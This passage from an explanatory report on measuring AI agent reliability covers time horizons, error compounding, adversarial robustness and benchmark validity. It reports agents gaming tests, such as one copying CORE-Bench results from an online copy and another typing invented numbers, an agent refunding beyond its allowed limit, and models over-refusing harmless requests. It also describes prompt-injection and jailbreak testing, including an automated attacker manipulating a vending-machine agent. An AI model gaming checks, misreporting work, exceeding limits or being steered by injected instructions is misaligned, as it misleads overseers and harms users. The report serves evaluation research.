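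METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the expanded task set "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had just reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for such errors. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than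 10% in every variation, so the trend is much better established than any model's horizon. The horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR added much longer tasks in a new round of measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* having predicted in January that horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance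 of exceeding 40 hours.

The new round also included work that a computer can't easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks that a computer can mark is therefore a poor guide to how models would handle a week of work that calls for judgement.

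A time horizon measured on software tasks is also a poor guide to short tasks in other fields. Suppose a refund takes a clerk five minutes. If an agent with a 12-hour horizon failed at the same rate per minute on refunds as on software, it would get 99.5% of them right. The best score in Wu and colleagues' customer-service test was 91.4%.

### How errors compound

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Its chance of getting through ten steps is about 0.90, which is the refund agent's score. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

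Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's data. If a task is a series of steps that can each end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps, the simplest assumption is a constant failure rate per minute of human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

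The horizon for success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. That is about a third of the half-life for 80% success and about 1/69 for 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

With METR's logistic curve, the time horizon shrinks even faster as the required success rate rises. The table compares the half-life model with a logistic curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The logistic curve's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues measured.

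| Required success rate | Longest task, half-life model | Longest task, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 19 seconds |

The models' 99% horizons differ by a factor of three, and METR has not measured which model is more accurate. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. For example, if 2% of the answer keys were wrong, even a perfect agent would score 98%. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates. In that case, with horizons doubling every four months, the half-life model implies that agents will reach 99% on tasks of a given length about two years after reaching 50%.

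### Whether the failure rate is constant

The 0.37 calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal, but an agent that notices a failed test can go back and fix the code. If it catches nine mistakes out of ten, its 1% error rate per step becomes a 0.1% rate of lasting errors, and it gets through 100 steps about 90% of the time. Kwa and colleagues compared about 30 failed runs from an older model with about 30 from a newer one, and found the newer model much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. Even with recovery, lasting errors could still occur at a constant rate, as the half-life model assumes, but nobody can work out that rate by counting mistakes.

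Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted the original data well, but the measured 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, shorter than the third that a constant rate predicts. Later analyses allowed the failure rate to change over time and found that it falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's revised view from 2026 that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that has survived the first hour of a task would be less likely to fail in the second.

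Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because it mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the failure rate is constant on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half of them and ten hours on the rest. The averaged curve shows a 28% chance of failure in the first hour, 22% in the second and 7% in the eleventh. The chance falls even though the rate on each task stays constant, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early and nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. Zhao proves that any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, and Kwa and colleagues' measurements fall in that range. When the ratio is below a quarter, the same curve could also come from tasks on which the failure rate rises.

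Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. If the failure rate λ is constant, two runs at a task of length t both succeed with probability (e^(−λt))² = e^(−2λt), the same probability as one success on a task twice as long. Likewise, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which that length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. On this reading, the result suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

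Even that reading holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. The assumption failed in three more experiments, including one with a model from another developer. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

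Extrapolating from the short-chain result would have overestimated success on longer chains. If every step were equally hard, an 87% success rate on 24 steps would imply at least 76% on 48, but the model completed even the first half of the 48-step runs only 72% of the time. Zhao also observed directly that the second half of these runs was far more error-prone than the first.

These were small open models doing artificial sums, and a frontier agent that can run its own checks may behave differently. But the results show that the error rate on a short task can understate the error rate on the same steps within a longer one. If the airline tested its agent on single refunds and then had it process forty in one session after a cancelled flight, it could not predict from the single-refund score how the fortieth customer would fare.

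## Robustness against deliberate attack

The tests described so far include careless customers, misinformed customers and faulty tools, but no attacker, such as a fraudster, who wants the refund agent to fail. Adversarial robustness is how well a system performs in the worst case an attacker can cause, given stated limits on what the attacker knows and can do. The tests of typos and timeouts instead measured average performance across accidental errors.

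A good average says little about the worst case. Suppose one message in a million makes the refund agent pay money it doesn't owe. At a thousand messages a day, honest customers would send such a message about once every three years. A fraudster who discovers one can send it every day. If L(x) is the loss when the agent receives input x, the two quantities are:

average loss = E[L(x)], over typical inputs

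worst-case loss = max L(x′), over every input x′ the attacker could produce

Nobody can try every input, so testers search for inputs that make the system fail and report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt does. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack proves a defence can be beaten, while the defender has to show that no attack works. Failed attacks can't show this, because a better attacker might succeed. If testers break 5 of 100 scenarios, at most 95 are secure, and a better attacker might leave only 40 unbroken. A benchmark score is therefore an upper bound on robustness in the scenarios tested.

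### What image classifiers taught

In image labeling, an adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a program mislabel it. In a common test, the attacker may change each pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 255, by up to 8, which a person would hardly notice. The standard attack calculates the gradient (how a small change to each pixel would affect the program's answer), moves every pixel a little in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeats.

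Some defences survived this attack only because they made the gradient useless. Images that fooled the program still existed, but the standard search could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which had been claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven relied on making the gradient useless. Using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, they broke six completely and one partially, within the limits the developers had set. On their own, the six kept at most 9% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training, which trains the program on attacked images, did not rely on a useless gradient and kept 47% on a standard set of small photographs.

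Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a useless gradient. One is that random guessing finds harmful images that the gradient search misses. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected that the list doesn't cover every case, so it can't settle whether a defence that adds random noise is robust.

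To make results comparable, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that has covered more than 120 image models. It runs AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, only some of which use the model's internals. Almost every defence was less robust under AutoAttack than its original publication had reported. Because developers could still tune a defence to beat AutoAttack, Croce and colleagues also invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

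*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark's default setting is unrealistically strong, because it alters images so much that even a simple detector catches nearly all the altered images. This is a fair objection to treating the scores as a measure of real-world risk. But AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, and researchers had already fooled a classifier and its detector at the same time.

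Measurement has improved more than defence since then. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) states that algorithms that need little computation now break image defences far more effectively than people can. According to the paper, the only training method that provides meaningful robustness generates new attacks throughout training, and it protects only against the kinds of change used in those attacks.

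### Mathematical guarantees

A proof avoids the problem of the better attacker. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one from any classifier that works well on noisy images. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original can't shift the vote by much, so a clear majority is safe from every small change. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability at least p_A and the runner-up at most p_B, the label can't change within a distance of

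R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Suppose σ is 0.5 and at least 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat", which leaves at most 10% for any other label. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. No attack that moves the image by less than 0.64 can change the answer, whoever designs it. (The software estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.)

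Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, for image changes within a distance of 0.5. This figure is a lower bound on robustness, and an attack gives an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two.

The guaranteed region is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing them all by less than half a brightness level would use up the whole 0.64. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that cover regions of other shapes, as well as work on the limits of smoothing. The guarantee also does not make the answer correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify regions around altered images where the smoothed classifier always gives the attacker's wrong label.

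For text, even defining a small change is hard. "Refund $50" and "Refund $500" differ by one character, while two honest requests for the same refund may share almost no words. A fraudster can also write a completely new message, which a guarantee about slight edits to an old one wouldn't cover. The airline can more easily guarantee limits on what the agent can do. The payment software's $500 limit holds for any message, provided the software is secure.

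### Language models against adaptive attackers

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

Nasr and colleagues, most of them from AI companies, repeated the 2018 exercise with 12 published defences against these two threats. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of known attacks or general search programs not adjusted to the defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. One detector did somewhat better, but 71% of attacks got past it. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand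 because automatic judges can also be fooled.

More than 500 people also took part in a competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical human attacker is better than the program.

In a later test, an automated attacker succeeded far more often than human attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. On OpenAI's copy of the scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers broke it in 13%. A certifier who had only the human result would have greatly overestimated GPT-5.1's robustness.

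OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, reports that single attempts against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on an outside benchmark of indirect injections, which are hidden in material the agent reads. The tests use different kinds of injection, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure how specific Sol's training was to GPT-Red. But 0.05% is a poor estimate of how often other attackers would succeed against Sol.

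The outside benchmark grew out of competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a centre at NIST, reports on one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) compiled a fixed set of 2,679 attacks from the successful attempts. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true, so a fixed set drawn mainly from weak models would make strong ones look more secure than they are.

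Fixed sets also go out of date. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced more than 62,000 successes. On a benchmark built from those attacks, most models committed nearly every kind of violation within ten queries. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it had stopped reporting this benchmark because its models were at or near the maximum score. Rerunning a competition gives testers fresh attacks, and Gray Swan reran its newer one several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

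### Persistence

If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For an attacker, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Against an agent that repels 99% of attacks, this probability is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500, assuming the attempts are independent.

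Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The likely reason for the difference is that some scenarios can be broken within a few attempts, while others can almost never be broken. An attacker who learns from each failure could still succeed more often than independent attempts would.

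Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also raise the risk of detection. The airline could lock an account after a few suspicious messages. But a fraudster may be able to practise elsewhere. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a close simulation and then used them on the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

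### What an attack score has to state

The same system can score very differently under different conditions. The table gives results from Nasr and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from VentureBeat, which summarized Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

| System | Lower attack success | Higher attack success | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, a defence against injections | 76% | 95% | Whether the attacker knew how the defence worked |
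| GPT-5.1 | 13% of scenarios | 84% of scenarios | Human attackers or GPT-Red |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | One attempt or 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% of attempts | 13 of 40 scenarios | Counting attempts or scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 4 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 scenarios | With or without a filter on incoming material |
| Claude Opus 4.6, up to 200 attempts | 0% | 78.6% | Coding or operating a graphical interface |

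The results also depend on how the attacker prepared. In the coding test of Opus 5, the attacking program had practised on the same scenarios, which Anthropic considers generous to the attacker. But it had practised against earlier models, and a program trained against Opus 5 might have broken more than 13 scenarios.

Headlines often omit these conditions. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers after no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That test used Anthropic's strongest safeguards and gave attackers ten attempts per scenario, compared with the 200 allowed in the coding test.

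*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The estimated cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

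Whether $14,000 is enough protection depends on how much an attacker gains from a successful attack. If breaking the refund agent cost that much and each fraudulent refund paid $500, the attacker would recover the money after 28 refunds. Successful attacks also differ in seriousness. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by their scope, their ease of use and the capability they give the attacker, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

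According to the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a model that fails FAR.AI's accompanying minimum standard certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, but a model that passes may still be insecure. A certifier could use such a test to reject systems, but would need other evidence to approve one.

Testers must also report exactly what they attacked. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without safety filters. Its scores for open models don't reflect any filters that an operator adds. So far, the index covers only common attack techniques. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't come first by refusing everything.

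An informative result for the refund agent might be that four professional testers, who knew its defences and could practise on a copy, broke 2 of 60 fraud scenarios with 200 attempts at each, while the agent still handled 90% of honest requests correctly. The result would also need a date and a version number, because robustness can change. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the jailbreak was addressed, and by the end of July Fable 5 was one of the two models that FAR.AI had failed to break.

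## Whether a score measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named for. A test of 60 fraud scenarios measures resistance to fraud only if the scenarios resemble what fraudsters try and the scoring catches every fraudulent refund the agent pays. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can observe reliability directly either. The airline can count its agent's failures on 50 cases, but it has to infer from them how dependable the agent is.

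Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several kinds of evidence for construct validity, including these:

- Content validity: whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the property. A refund test without group bookings has a gap.
- Convergent validity: whether tests of the same property agree. If two refund tests rank ten agents in unrelated orders, they can't both be measuring the same thing.
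- Discriminant validity: whether tests of different properties give different results. If a "refund safety" test always ranks agents in the same order as an arithmetic test, it may just be another arithmetic test.

### A repeatable score can be wrong

Repeating a test can't show that it is valid, because the test may give the same wrong answer every time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that ends every conversation immediately scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. In some of these tasks, the customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database and the agent passes by doing nothing. The agent is also perfectly consistent, scoring 38% on both pass@k and pass^k for every k.

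On a set of 50 tasks, 38% is 19 tasks that an agent can pass without doing anything. An agent that passes 45 tasks, or 90%, could have passed all 19 of those and only 26 of the 31 that require it to do something, or 84%. It may well have refused the 19 requests for the right reasons, but a crash would have earned the same score on them.

Agents can also skip the work a test is supposed to measure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes shortcuts on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research by running its code. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the result in an online copy of the benchmark, and one using DeepSeek-V3 typed in invented numbers after its script failed.

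### Errors in τ-bench's answer key

According to Rabanser and colleagues, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions among the faults. Some tasks also requested actions that were impossible because the dates involved had already passed.

Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 clean ones and found significantly higher accuracy on the clean set for every agent. The nine most robust agents in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* have accuracies of 32% to 59%. The nine most robust in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which may not be the same agents, have accuracies of 45% to 83%.

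Calibration improved most, and wrong answer keys can distort it a lot. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on every task and actually gets 90% right. If 10 of the 50 answer keys are wrong, the agent fails those ten tasks and passes 36 of the other 40. Its measured accuracy is 72%, so its measured calibration error is 0.18 instead of zero. Consistency didn't reliably improve, probably because failing a faulty task every time counts as consistent.

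The cleaned scores could be somewhat too high. If reviewers look hardest at the tasks that agents fail, they will find more right answers marked wrong than wrong answers marked right. Dropping faulty tasks also doesn't change the scoring rule, so an agent that does nothing would still pass any remaining task in which it should refuse.

### How common these problems are

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts examined how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored the property it was meant to measure. About 78% of the papers defined that property, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% chose some tasks because they were easy to obtain. Such tasks can bias a test in ways that are hard to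 notice. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to its arithmetic with harder numbers.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The rest gave readers no direct way to tell whether a two-point lead was due to luck. About 53% offered at least some evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

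*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorts the criticisms in about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity and gaming. In one case, a model seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually detecting the chest drains used to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. The review shows the range of faults but not how common they are, because it deliberately collected papers about faults.

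Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 covered only known dangers with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, and that 143 relied on single-turn exchanges. Pass-or-fail rates were the main or only measure in 166. Only 36 distinguished minor harms from serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines. Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations to benchmark developers:

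1. State which risks the benchmark leaves out.
2. Search for new kinds of failure as well as testing known ones.
3. Treat familiar machine-learning problems, such as unfamiliar data, as safety problems.
4. Weight failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in use.
5. Base severity ratings on an established framework.
6. Report uncertainty and add a safety margin.
7. Define each harm and state whose values the definition reflects.
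8. Record the exact versions of models, prompts and automated judges.
9. Check the tasks against real conversations.
10. Keep revising the benchmark with the people it concerns.

Claude 3 Haiku illustrates the fourth recommendation. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Multiplying the share it didn't refuse by the share of real conversations on each subject gives about 1 self-harm failure and 7 hate failures per 100,000 requests of all kinds. The gap is this wide because the model fails about twice as often on hateful requests, which are also almost three times as common.

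Weighting a score by how much each model is used can also change what it measures. In a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in suicide-attempt scenarios is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The gap comes mainly from the assumption that ChatGPT has 59% of use and Claude 3%. A health department might want that estimate, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two.

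### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergence and discrimination directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They labelled each benchmark with a concept such as reasoning, bias or refusal, based on its developers' description. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which rankings depended on answer formatting. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

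Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked models in similar ways, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. Within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, correlations between benchmarks were frequently close to zero or negative, so a model's rank on one bias test is weak evidence of its rank on another.

Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers with a standard model from educational testing:

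P(model i gets item j right) = σ(θ_i − b_j)

Here θ_i is the ability of model i, b_j is the difficulty of item j, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two versions were fitted to each pair of benchmarks, one giving each model a single ability and the other giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. Both were then used to predict answers held back from the fitting. If separate abilities predict much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

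The predictions were scored by the area under the ROC curve, the measure of discrimination used for confidence scores. Predictions based on separate abilities scored higher by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks when the benchmarks had the same label. The gain was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks but only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" don't correspond to different abilities in this data.

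The choice of models may partly explain that result. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and very small models tend to do badly at everything, which makes any two capability tests agree. The findings held when Desai and colleagues split the models by release date, but splitting them by size would be a better check.

The scoring method also affected the rankings. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When the analysis distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the effect of the label disappeared.

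Some benchmarks seem mislabeled. In one item from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy had a correlation 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, but BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. By contrast, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, fitted its own label far better than any capability label.

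Low agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. "Bias" may likewise cover several separate faults, in which case good tests of each could disagree. But a developer who reports results from only one of those tests can't claim to have measured bias in general.

### Whether safety scores track general capability

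In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that many widely used safety benchmarks, including ETHICS and TruthfulQA, correlated strongly with general capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

The newer results support this suspicion for some kinds of safety benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Refusal followed a different pattern, in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Using separate abilities for these two labels improved prediction more (0.062) than doing so for any other pair. Averaging the two scores would hide the trade-off between them.

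A correlation with capability isn't always a fault. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation on the airline tasks. An agent that gets better at arithmetic will make fewer of these errors, and customers will be safer. The correlation is a problem when a developer uses the score as evidence of something more than capability, such as a willingness to follow rules. To check whether the score measures anything more, testers could compare equally capable models or statistically remove the effect of general ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did neither.

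Higher capability can also lower a safety score. DecodingTrust-Fair has models predict whether people earn more than $50,000 from details such as education, race and gender, and it penalises differences between groups. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to score worse on this benchmark, perhaps because they had learned more about existing inequality.

### What the HarmBench score combines

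*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a single safety benchmark measures a single property, using results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted by Stanford. Four of the leaderboard's five datasets appear to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. In three of these, models pass 92% to 94% of the items, which leaves too little variation to analyse. In the fourth, HarmBench, they pass 67%.

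The data covered 81 models and 398 requests. Of the requests, 199 asked directly for harmful help, 99 placed such a request in a longer context, and 100 asked for copyrighted text. Two language models graded every reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only when both gave it full marks.

If refusing harmful requests is a single property, one number per model should be enough to predict its results, once the analysis allows for differences between requests. Stewart and colleagues compared that assumption with versions that gave each model several traits:

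P(model i passes item j) = σ(Σ_k a_jk (θ_ik − b_jk))

The sum runs over the traits k, and a_jk is how sharply item j separates models on trait k. In the main version, each of the three types of request had its own trait. Each version was fitted to 80% of the results and used to predict the rest, with five different splits.

Predictions were scored by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the actual result. Lower scores are better. The best version with one trait scored 0.322 and the version with three scored 0.258, so the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%. Seven traits, one for each subject area, scored 0.255, so the evidence against a single trait is clearer than the evidence for any particular number of traits.

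Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the copyright trait. A model that never memorised a novel can't recite it, so it can pass a copyright item without any tendency to refuse. Without the copyright items, two traits still beat one on every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293, or roughly 76% against 75%. A single score for the remaining requests would therefore lose little.

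Suppose model A passes all 298 direct and contextual requests but reproduces the copyrighted text every time. Model B passes all 100 copyright items but helps with 100 of the 298 direct and contextual requests. Both score 75% (298 of 398 items), although B is far more dangerous.

Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. If the score measures one property, models with the same overall refusal ability should do equally well on each item, whichever company made them. They didn't on 13 items. When the researchers instead matched models on refusal ability for the relevant type of request, only one item still showed a difference. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between companies came from combining different behaviours in one score. Real differences may still exist, because the researchers matched models using the same items they were checking,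 which could have hidden those differences.

### What an imperfect measure is good for

A test with known faults can still be useful for a narrow purpose. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) severely criticizes benchmarks but cites a distinction between four purposes they can serve: developing a system, selecting one, deciding whether to deploy it, and researching what it can do.

Developers mostly need to compare versions. If 12 of 50 answer keys are wrong, the old and new versions of the refund agent lose about the same number of points, so a fall from 34 passes to 20 still shows that something broke. The comparison stops working if the developers start tuning the agent to match the wrong keys.

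When someone is choosing between models, a rough test can remove weak candidates but may not separate the best ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning the top models' scores were too close together to distinguish them well. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can be enough to rank models on overall safety for some purposes. But a buyer who cares about one kind of harm needs a separate score for it.

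Researchers can learn from a single failure even when the average score is meaningless. For example, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes an agent that refunded $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions allowed $100.

A decision to deploy the agent depends on its actual failure rate, so errors in the test no longer cancel out. If the answer key were wrong 1% of the time, the test could not show whether the agent meets a limit of one misdirected payment in ten thousand.

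## Whether a test result predicts behaviour in use

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts later behaviour outside the test. Construct validity doesn't guarantee it. A refund test could have a perfect answer key and measure exactly what it is meant to, and the agent could still perform worse in its first month than the airline expected, because customers make different requests from those in the test or because the agent has changed since the test.

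### The mix of requests

Engineers call the kinds of demand a system meets in use, together with their frequencies, its operational profile. If requests of kind c make up a share w_c of the total, and the agent succeeds on a fraction s_c of them, its overall success rate is

Σ w_c × s_c

Suppose the refund agent is good at cancellations and poor at group bookings. The table shows its overall success rate for the mix of requests in the test and for the mix in the ski season.

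| Kind of request | Success rate | Share in the test | Share in the ski season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 96% | 70% | 30% |
| Missed connection | 84% | 20% | 40% |
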